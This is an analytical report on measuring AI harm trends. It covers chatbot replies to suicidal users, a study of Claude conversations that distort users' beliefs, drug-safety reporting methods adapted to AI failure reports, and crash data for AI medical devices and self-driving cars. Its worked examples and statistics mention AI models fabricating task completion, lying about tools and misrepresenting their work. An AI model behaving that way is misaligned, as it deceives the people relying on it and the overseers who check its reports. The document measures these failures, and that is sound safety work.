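Changing any part of the question can change the answer:

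| Part | Their choice | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations with US users | Counting only teenagers would fit many of the best-known cases, but OpenAI's figures don't separate ages. |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicide or self-harm | With all conversations as the denominator, a boom in coding questions would make chatbots look safer. |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them | Counting deaths would give far smaller numbers and raise the question of what caused each one. |
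| Timeframe | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 | Dating cases by discovery would move some into a later year. |

A case in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) shows why the timeframe matters. A 29-year-old woman confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025, so the conversations must have begun in 2024. Her parents learned of them months after her death, after a friend asked to see her laptop.

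A question can also be too narrow. Entries about adults or suicide attempts would only partly match a question limited to teenagers who died. Mengesha and colleagues treat many partial matches as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question.

### Twelve entries and up to 110,025 cases

The researchers had a language model read the AI Incident Database, pick out the entries that matched the question, and estimate the lowest and highest number of cases in each.

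| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated cases | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

Both entries for 2024 describe individual suicides. Six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three describe safety tests that drew out harmful replies. The other three each cover many people or chatbots: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, OpenAI's disclosure, and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The disclosure and the review account for almost all of the estimated cases.

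With those two entries included, the number of cases rises at least 5,000-fold. Individual cases rise from two to six, which could easily be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, eight cases would split at least that unevenly between two years about 29% of the time.

The estimate for OpenAI's disclosure is also hard to defend. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, so the disclosure implies more than 200,000 American users a week, which is above the highest estimate for the whole year. More importantly, OpenAI's 0.15% would include a user whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line, and that user doesn't belong in a count of conversations where the chatbot failed.

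The jump also depends on OpenAI's decision to publish. Some users were surely in similar distress in 2024, but no company had published an estimate of how many. If Google published the same statistic for its chatbot Gemini next year, the count could jump again even if Gemini had not changed.

Mengesha and colleagues checked their language model against human raters and found similar agreement on which entries matched. They report no such agreement for the number of cases per entry. Under their procedure, the analyst should not draw a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 has two. They call the database counts unrepresentative but note that the counts point in the same direction as their main estimate.

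The OECD's monitor has the same problem with summaries. One entry, *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025), combines multiple reports and lawsuits and covers three deaths. It would be safer to list such summaries separately and count only individual cases.

### Users in distress and replies that fail them

The number of failures depends on how many users are in distress and how well the chatbot responds:

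failing conversations = all conversations × share with a user in distress × share of those in which the chatbot fails

The first two terms give the exposure, and the last is the failure rate. OpenAI published these estimates of distress:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

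The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. The two columns also use different units: one gives the share of users and the other the share of messages. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users counts only explicit ones. Comparing 0.15% of users in one year with 0.05% of messages in the next would therefore wrongly suggest a two-thirds fall.

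None of these figures measures how well ChatGPT replied. The 0.15% could rise because more people in crisis turned to ChatGPT, because users became more open, because OpenAI got better at detecting distress, or because ChatGPT itself made some users worse. In the last case, bad replies in one month would lead to more users in crisis the next. An analyst couldn't detect this from a weekly percentage and would have to follow the same users over time.

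OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low rates, and that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It also says future figures may not be comparable with these. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% would therefore mean little unless OpenAI also applied any new method to old conversations.

### How much GPT-5 improved

When OpenAI published its distress figures, it also claimed progress. On 3 October 2025 it had updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It compared the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5 and, in some tests, with the older GPT-4o. The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm, including two tests from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

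| Measure | Compared with | Fall in failing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | August GPT-5 | 65% |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by AI | Previous GPT-5 | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Test on users' intent to harm themselves | August GPT-5 | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
| Test on requests for self-harm instructions | August GPT-5 | 44% (from 19.5% to 11.0%) |
| Review by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% |

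All five measures show an improvement, so the update probably was better. The size of the improvement is less certain, because clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time across all the mental health topics they reviewed.

The tests may exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail a random 10% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time, although neither is better. OpenAI's tests are less extreme, but this effect may partly explain why the failure rate for psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the test (from 73% to 8%) but by only an estimated 65% in real traffic.

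The real-traffic estimate avoids this problem but has no baseline. A 65% fall would leave a failure rate of 3.5% if 10% of replies to users at risk of suicide had failed before, or 0.35% if 1% had. With one such reply for each of 1.2 million users a week, those rates would mean 42,000 or 4,200 failures a week.

OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to the new model together with other safeguards. It had also started to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changed the mix of models answering them. A fall from rerouting helps users just as much, but it doesn't show that any single version improved by 65%.

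### From ChatGPT to all US chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to answer their question for all chatbots in the United States:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the 18% in the United States, and scaled the result up by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users sought support about suicide or self-harm each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
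3. They estimated from OpenAI's tests that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

So the exposure tripled, failures rose 1.7-fold, and the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

The totals are probably much too high, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the totals are all too high by the same proportion, the trend would be unaffected.

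A more serious weakness is that the fall in the failure rate comes from the study's inputs and isn't an independent finding. The researchers calculated failures by multiplying exposure by the failure rate, so dividing failures by exposure gives back the rate they put in. The rates behind the fall from 60% to 33% are averages of OpenAI's own test results, weighted by monthly use, and the researchers applied them to every chatbot. By the end of 2025, other companies had about 40% of the traffic. Character.AI's personas, for instance, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, so GPT-5's progress is weak evidence that they improved too.

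### The four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues classify each question by two trends, the exposure and the harm per exposure:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
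| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

If either trend is nearly flat or too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable.

The suicide question is classified as "mitigating", but this label could mislead because the estimated number of failures rose by 1.6 million. The researchers therefore want people to read the trajectory alongside the totals.

To express their uncertainty, they give each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in both years) a factor u. The true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. They chose u = 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer draws random values for all four quantities many times and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

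With these inputs, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat. The published result for mitigating is lower, at 58.6%, because the method then makes a deduction for uncertainty about the direction of each trend:

classifiable share = |P(exposure rises) − P(exposure falls)| × |P(harm rate rises) − P(harm rate falls)|

Exposure almost certainly rose, so the first factor is about 1. The second is 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. The method splits this 68% between mitigating and escalating in the ratio 82 to 14, which gives 58.6% and 9.8% before rounding. The remaining 31.6% counts as unclassifiable. The 58.6% is a cautious score, because on the researchers' own assumptions the probability that the harm rate fell while exposure rose is 82%.

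The score depends on factors the researchers call rough estimates. Using u = 3 for harm would lower it to about 39%, and u = 1.5 would raise it to about 79%. The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although an error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out.

### What the yearly totals hide

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods can't reveal a rise and fall within one of them. Their own inputs contain an example. Applying their three steps to single months gives these estimates:

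| Month | Failure rate | Failing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 60% | about 136,000 |
| July 2025 | 60% | about 600,000 |
| December 2025 | 8% | about 129,000 |

The July figure assumes steady growth in users during 2025. On these numbers, failures peaked in the summer and by December had fallen slightly below their January 2024 level, even though the total for 2025 was 1.7 times the total for 2024. Someone relying on the yearly totals in early 2026 would have wrongly concluded that the problem was growing.

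The fall in failing conversations depends on the failure rate dropping by 87%, from 60% to 8%. The clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 found a drop of only 52%. If that applied here, the rate in December would have been 29%, with about 470,000 failing conversations, more than three times as many as in January 2024. OpenAI could settle this by publishing each version's failure rate in real traffic.

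### Updates since October 2025

OpenAI's later updates report further improvements but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In difficult tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations. They improved by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model. OpenAI again gives no starting rate, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

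In August 2026, NPR still used the 0.15% figure from October 2025. For 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week, up from 1.2 million. For the 1.2 billion users ChatGPT had by the autumn, it would be 1.8 million. The estimate has grown only because the number of users has grown, since nobody has published a new measurement of the percentage.

The closest thing to a later failure rate is a comparison for a related problem, replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. The OpenAI study of 20 kinds of misbehaviour found that these were about 2.5 times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. So a failure can become more common in a later version even after a large improvement in an earlier one.

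Lawsuits may also raise incident counts for 2026. OpenAI said in its February update that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file new cases. The new cases could produce a burst of news stories about conversations with versions that OpenAI has since replaced.

Outside testers can check newer safeguards, but they can't measure how often those safeguards fail in ordinary use. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than a dozen accounts and published the results in October 2026 (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). It found that parents often got late alerts or none when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link their account,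 so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Missing alerts should also be counted separately from bad replies, because they are different failures.

### Vulnerable users and distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured users' condition separately from the assistant's behaviour in a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In about 1 in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to their safety. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

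The study calls the wider problem *disempowerment*, which means that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that their judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 18 of every 100,000 conversations, often after sending a message that Claude had drafted. That is probably an undercount, since users who regret a message may never tell Claude.

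These rates are imprecise. The first screening step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. The model that rated severity was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart.

Neither rate can be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of weekly users and defined vulnerability to include much more than suicidal thoughts.

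Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment. The rate also varied by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and wellness, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Claude's overall rate could therefore rise simply because more people in crisis used it, or because fewer people used it for coding.

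This makes it harder to interpret the upward trend the researchers found in conversations rated by users between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially in the same data. The researchers doubt that people's lives became so much harder in a year. They think users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

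A change in which users rate their conversations can create a trend by itself. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations have the potential for disempowerment, and that users rate 1% of all conversations. The rated sample then has 10 such conversations out of 1,000, or 1%. If Claude gets better at coding, users in the other conversations may have fewer mistakes to complain about and rate half as often. The sample then has 10 such conversations out of 505, or about 2%, although their share of all conversations is still 1%.

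In the rated conversations, signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values rose in the summer of 2025 but fell again by the end of the period, which is another reason not to assume that the problem is steadily getting worse. The December 2025 sample does not depend on which users choose to rate their conversations, but it covers only one week. Repeating it with the same definitions and graders would show whether the rate is rising across all conversations. Recording the user's vulnerability, the topic and the model version for each conversation would help to show why.

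## Drug and medical device reports: signals without a denominator

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send drug regulators reports of suspected side effects, but nobody files a report when a drug causes no trouble. Regulators have nothing like an AI company's conversation logs, but they have worked with these reports for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of reporting a "critical first step" towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, and cites the US systems for drugs and vaccines.

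### Comparing reports with other reports

An analyst who doesn't know how many people use a product can use *disproportionality* analysis to check whether one failure makes up an unusually large share of its reports. Suppose a website has collected 1,000 failure reports about AI models, and 100 of them describe fabricated task completion, in which a model claims to have finished work it didn't do.

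| | Fabricated completion | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (a) | 160 (b) | 200 |
| Other models | 60 (c) | 740 (d) | 800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.20/0.075 = 2.7

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the odds:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = 0.25/0.081 = 3.1

The standard error of ln(ROR) is √(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/60 + 1/740) = 0.22, so the 95% interval is 2.0 to 4.8. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, uses a common rule that counts a combination of product and problem as disproportionate if it has at least three reports and the lower limit of the ROR's interval is above 1. By that rule, fabricated completion is a *signal* for Model A, which means it is worth investigating. *Venous Thromboembolism and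 Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* treats its own signals as hypotheses, not as measures of risk.

### Shrinkage for small counts

A database with 50 models and 40 kinds of failure has 2,000 combinations, and many of them will contain only one or two reports. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports of some combination and finds one, the ratio is 10, but a single report is very weak evidence. *Shrinkage* pulls such ratios towards 1. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* does this by adding half a report to both the observed count O and the expected count E:

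shrunk ratio = (O + ½)/(E + ½)

E is the number of reports on the product times the number of reports of the problem, divided by all reports. For Model A, E is 200 × 100/1,000 = 20, and the shrunk ratio is 40.5/20.5, or about 2.0. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the *information component* (IC), which has an approximate lower limit of

IC − 3.3/√(O + ½) − 2/(O + ½)^1.5

All four rows below have a raw ratio of 10. The last column converts the lower limit back into a ratio.

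| Observed | Expected | Shrunk ratio | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

After shrinkage, a single report no longer counts as a signal, three reports barely do, and an estimate based on a hundred reports hardly changes. Shrinkage accounts for chance variation but does not correct for biased reporting.

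### What cancels out and what doesn't

The method works without a denominator because both cells in a row of the first table have the same exposure, which cancels out of a/b and c/d.

Much of the reporting probability cancels too. If it is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the model and one that depends only on the failure, neither affects the ROR. It doesn't matter if Model A's users complain more than other people, or if everyone reports deleted files more readily than invented facts. The ROR is biased when Model A's users are especially likely to report a particular failure.

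| Change to the example | ROR |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| Half of all reports go missing | 3.1 |
| News about fabricated completion in all models doubles those reports everywhere | 3.1 |
| News about fabricated completion in Model A doubles those reports for Model A only | 6.2 |
| Every failure of Model A becomes twice as common | 3.1 |
| Model A's other failures become half as common | 6.2 |

In the third row, the PRR falls from 2.7 to 2.4, which is one reason to prefer the ROR. The fourth row shows *publicity bias*, and news stories about AI failures usually name a product.

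The problems in the last two rows aren't caused by reporting. The ROR describes the mix of a model's failures, so it can't detect a model that gets worse at everything, and it flags a model that has improved at everything except one task.

### Two drugs

Drug regulators receive reports of only a small fraction of side effects. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. Serious reactions were therefore perhaps two or three times as likely to be reported. This difference would cancel out of the ROR only if it were the same for every drug.

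The method worked well for rifabutin, an antibiotic that Evans, Waller and Davis used as an example in the 2001 paper that made the PRR popular. Of 55 British reports on rifabutin, 41 described uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. Among reports on all other drugs, the share was about 1 in 800, so the PRR was nearly 600. Rifabutin does cause uveitis, especially at high doses. Differences in reporting could not plausibly produce a ratio that large for a rare and distinctive problem.

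Reports were much less reliable for dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many reports of serious bleeding. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report another case, while bleeding on a new drug seemed worth reporting. In 2012 the FDA checked insurance and administrative records and found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 found that those on dabigatran had more bleeding in the stomach and gut than those on warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths.

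A new AI version is in a similar position to dabigatran. People who no longer report an old model's invented facts may well report the same failure in a model that the developer has just advertised as more reliable.

### Masking

Many reports of a problem in one product can hide the same problem in another. Suppose the website adds Model B, which has 200 reports, 150 of them about fabricated completion. The comparison group for Model A now has 210 such reports out of 1,000, and Model A's ROR drops from 3.1 to 0.9. The signal disappears even though Model A hasn't changed. The analyst can recover it by leaving Model B out of the comparison.

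Masking can also happen within a product. If a viral post about Model A's rudeness brings in 200 extra complaints about it, fabricated completion falls from 20% of Model A's reports to 10%. The ROR is then 1.4, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.1, so this signal disappears too. An analyst who removes the rudeness reports from both groups will find the signal again.

### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

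The FDA also collects reports on medical devices, in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* cites an analysis that found over 4.4 million initial reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

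Very few of these reports concern devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to such devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports, which concerned only 36 of 691 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found reports on 52 of 903 devices. A Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025.

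The studies cover different periods and match reports to devices differently. Lin and colleagues used the FDA's authorisation numbers, while Ren and colleagues searched for device and manufacturer names. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear.

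A report about an AI-enabled device also doesn't necessarily describe an AI failure. Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted, at least 115 (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others could be about hardware faults, such as a cracked handle or a flat battery.

### Two products, 63% of the reports

In the data from Babic and colleagues, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the 943 reports and the Dario blood glucose monitor for 275, which together make up 63%. The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in their table add up to 82%. They warn against concluding that these two products are bad, because the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

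This concentration makes disproportionality unstable, as a calculation from the same table shows. Of the 275 reports on the Dario monitor, 42 are classified as injuries, compared with 42 of the 668 reports on everything else. The ROR is 2.7, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.2, which is a clear signal. But nearly half of the comparison reports are about the microbe machine, an unrelated product that stays in the laboratory and has only three injury reports. Without those reports, the ROR falls to 1.4, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.3, and the signal disappears.

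AI reports could easily have the same problem. If ChatGPT supplied most of the reports in a database, the ROR for any other model would mainly compare that model with ChatGPT.

Manufacturers also differ in how readily they report, as *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) notes in its analysis of 8,617 reports on devices for removing blood clots. If a company reports every trivial malfunction, injuries will make up a small share of its reports. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* compares four heart catheters whose share of injury reports ranges from 29% to 72%. Company-level reporting habits can't fully explain that range, because Medtronic makes both the catheter with 29% and another with 68%. But the shares alone don't show whether the catheter with 68% injures more patients or malfunctions less.

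### Missing and misleading fields

Many reports lack basic information. In the sample from Babic and colleagues, none of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date and 30% lack the occupation of the person who reported it. Across all devices in MAUDE, 22% of reports lack the date and 13% lack the occupation. Without a date, an analyst can't narrow down the software version.

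Even the fields that people fill in can mislead. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the Dario monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. One injury report described a heart scan that wrongly came back clear, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. By contrast, a remote heart-monitoring platform has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

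Standard categories can also split a single failure. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* describes 11 reports from early 2025 about one fault in a knee surgery system, whose software failed to warn surgeons that a planned cut might notch the thigh bone. The Australian database files five of these reports under protective measures, three under software, two under output and one under mechanical failure. A rule that requires at least three reports in a category would ignore the last two groups. Seven of the 11 reports arrived on the same day, probably because a company submitted them as a batch, so a weekly outbreak alarm could have falsely signalled a sudden rise in failures.

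Individual reports can't capture some failures. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since an 80% chance allows for healthy patients, so the error is visible only across the whole group. AI models that sound too confident have the same kind of fault, and a user who has seen one wrong answer can't report it.

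An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues looked for each of their 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 826 appeared in neither. Manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826 devices, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. Reports are still somewhat informative, since the recall rate was 2.7% for devices in neither source and 50% for the 16 devices in both.

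### Before and after an AI update

The closest example in these data to a comparison of AI versions is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, after the device had been on sale for about three years. Until then, the FDA had received eight reports about the device, including one about an injury. By late 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 more, and at least 10 people had been injured, according to the Reuters investigation.

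That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year. But injuries make up about the same share of reports, around one in ten compared with one in eight before, so a disproportionality test finds no signal. The device may have become nine times as likely to fail in every way, or it may be unchanged and surgeons used it nine times as often. Telling these apart requires the number of operations before and after the update, which the news report doesn't include.

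Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a link. Publicity about the lawsuits could also bias later reports towards the alleged failure.

Comparisons like this are possible only when an update is famous enough for outsiders to know its date. None of the three academic studies breaks its counts down by software version. Ong and colleagues found that regulatory databases vary in how well they link records to device versions and updates. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates, and notes that the links between updates and adverse events are incomplete. So even where a regulator knows that the software changed, an outsider often can't find out which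 version a report concerns.

### Can the method compare AI versions?

Disproportionality can show that the mix of reported failures differs between two versions. It can't show which version fails more often. OpenAI's log study, with its measured rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose users had reported the same small fraction of all eight failures listed earlier from that study, for both versions:

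| Failure | Change in actual rate | ROR, GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying About Tools | 3.2-fold rise | 2.8 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 1% rise | 0.67 |
| Harassment | 13% rise | 0.84 |

The method would have picked out the large rise in lying about tools. It would also have made GPT-5.4 look better than GPT-5.2 at reporting its work honestly and avoiding harassment, although dishonest reporting and harassment had both become slightly more common. Their shares fell only because other failures grew faster. These results assume perfectly even reporting, which is the best case for the method.

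The method is still useful as a screen for large, specific changes. If fabricated completion's share of reports triples from one version to the next, the developer has good reason to search its logs. A modest difference in publicity or users could produce a ratio of 1.3, so a ratio that small isn't a good reason to search. The best comparison group is usually the previous version of the same product, because the two versions are likely to have similar users doing similar work. Comparing a coding agent with a companion chatbot would mostly show that people use them for different things.

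A report form designed for this purpose would need to record:

- **The exact version**, including the software build and settings. Users rarely know this, so the product should fill it in automatically.
- **Two dates**, one for the failure and one for the report.
- **The type of failure**, from a fixed list that allows several answers, with a free-text description so that analysts can reclassify old reports when the list changes.
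- **The task and the tools** the model had, so that analysts can compare similar uses.
- **A conversation or session number**, which would let the developer confirm what happened and remove duplicates.
- **The reason for reporting**, including whether the person had recently seen news about the same failure.

The last item would give analysts a rough check on publicity bias. They could recalculate the ROR without reports from people who had seen the news and see whether the signal remained.

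Existing legal duties for frontier developers require far less than this. Even a perfect form would leave out exposure, meaning how much each version was used. Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices file quarterly updates when they substantially change the training data or the conditions of use. An AI company could include in such an update the number of conversations or agent sessions each version had handled. Differences in reporting would still distort comparisons between versions, but readers could distinguish a version that had become worse at everything from one that had become more popular.

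## Self-driving cars: crash reports with miles driven

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report their crashes and the distance they drive, so outsiders can calculate a failure rate. Federal reports also include the software version. Reports about drugs, medical devices and chatbots lack this combination.

### Two sets of reporting rules

California gives companies ten days to report a collision. They must also report their total autonomous miles once a year, and they face penalties if they don't.

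The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a September 2025 entry about a crash between a bus and a stopped car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car was towed away, which was enough to require a report within five days. The entry lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" (ADS is short for automated driving system) and records the road type and the weather.

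A June 2025 amendment to the order changed which crashes companies must report. For minor crashes of driverless cars, the threshold rose from any property damage to more than $1,000. For driver-assistance systems, a tow-away alone no longer required a report. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five. If a robotaxi company had 40 minor crashes a month and a quarter caused less than $1,000 of damage, its reported count would have dropped to 30 without any change in its driving. An analyst can avoid this break in the data by counting only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag went off.

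The order also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA opened the investigation in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) five days after the collision, because of a crash report. Waymo's cars were also driving past stopped school buses, but they hadn't hit anyone, so NHTSA learned about it from the news media.

### Press reports compared with official ones

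Abraham and colleagues used California's records to test how much an analyst can learn from the news. Their news data, from the AI Incident Database, covered 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of months had no incidents.

From 2019 on, the press series never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official series had as many as 22 collisions. The two were only weakly correlated (0.123), so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for late coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

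The researchers also sorted each month into one of their six phases, once using the press data and once using the official data. The two classifications agreed in about 13 of 85 months, against about 8 expected by chance. (The dates in the paper, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.) They had to disagree in 46 months, because the press data had no incidents in those months and the official data had no month classed as empty. In the other 39 months, they agreed a third of the time, against about a fifth expected by chance.

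The two series even moved in opposite directions after the best-known incident, in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise suspended its service. Over the next six months, its officially reported collisions fell to almost none, while incidents reported in the press rose.

For December 2020 to November 2024, the researchers could calculate the number of press-reported incidents per million miles driven. The raw count was flat, while the measured rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The data fit that explanation but don't establish that the rate truly fell, because a trend this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

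Over the full decade, the researchers' regression implies that incidents reported in the press rose about 3.5-fold while driving grew roughly 100-fold, so incidents per mile fell by a factor of nearly 30. The cars may have become much safer, or newspapers may have stopped covering small collisions. Collisions per mile from official reports would help separate these explanations, because companies have to report a collision whether or not it is news.

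### Six hidden states and an expert's reading

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the press data. In this model, each month belongs to one of several unobserved states, each with its own typical level of incidents. Fitting the model gives an estimate of the most likely state for each month. They chose six states to match their six phases. The data were too sparse to show how many states there were.

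The model separated a low baseline from elevated months and rare spikes. Two other methods gave a similar pattern, which is useful confirmation, but a simple plot of the counts would show much the same.

The results were too unstable to support a decision. Two of the six phases never occurred, and raising one threshold moved 26 months, a fifth of the series, from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". The researchers also looked at 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, that they expected to raise or lower incidents. None had a statistically significant effect, and eight coincided with a change in the opposite direction to the one expected.

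The researchers also applied expert judgement. They removed incidents with Tesla cars, because a person was supervising those cars, and read the remaining reports from California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. The statistical rules had labelled the latest month "rapid expansion", whereas the researchers attributed the changes to which companies were driving and how much they drove.

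The researchers say the method identified two of the most important shifts in the official data. The nearest shifts came six months before Cruise's expansion and two months before its withdrawal, so the match is loose. The researchers also knew the industry's history when they read the reports. A fairer test would use experts who didn't know how events turned out.

Their reading relies on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that incidents within a fixed area therefore depend mainly on miles driven. But an update Waymo released in August 2025 made its cars more dangerous in one situation.

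### Waymo and stopped school buses

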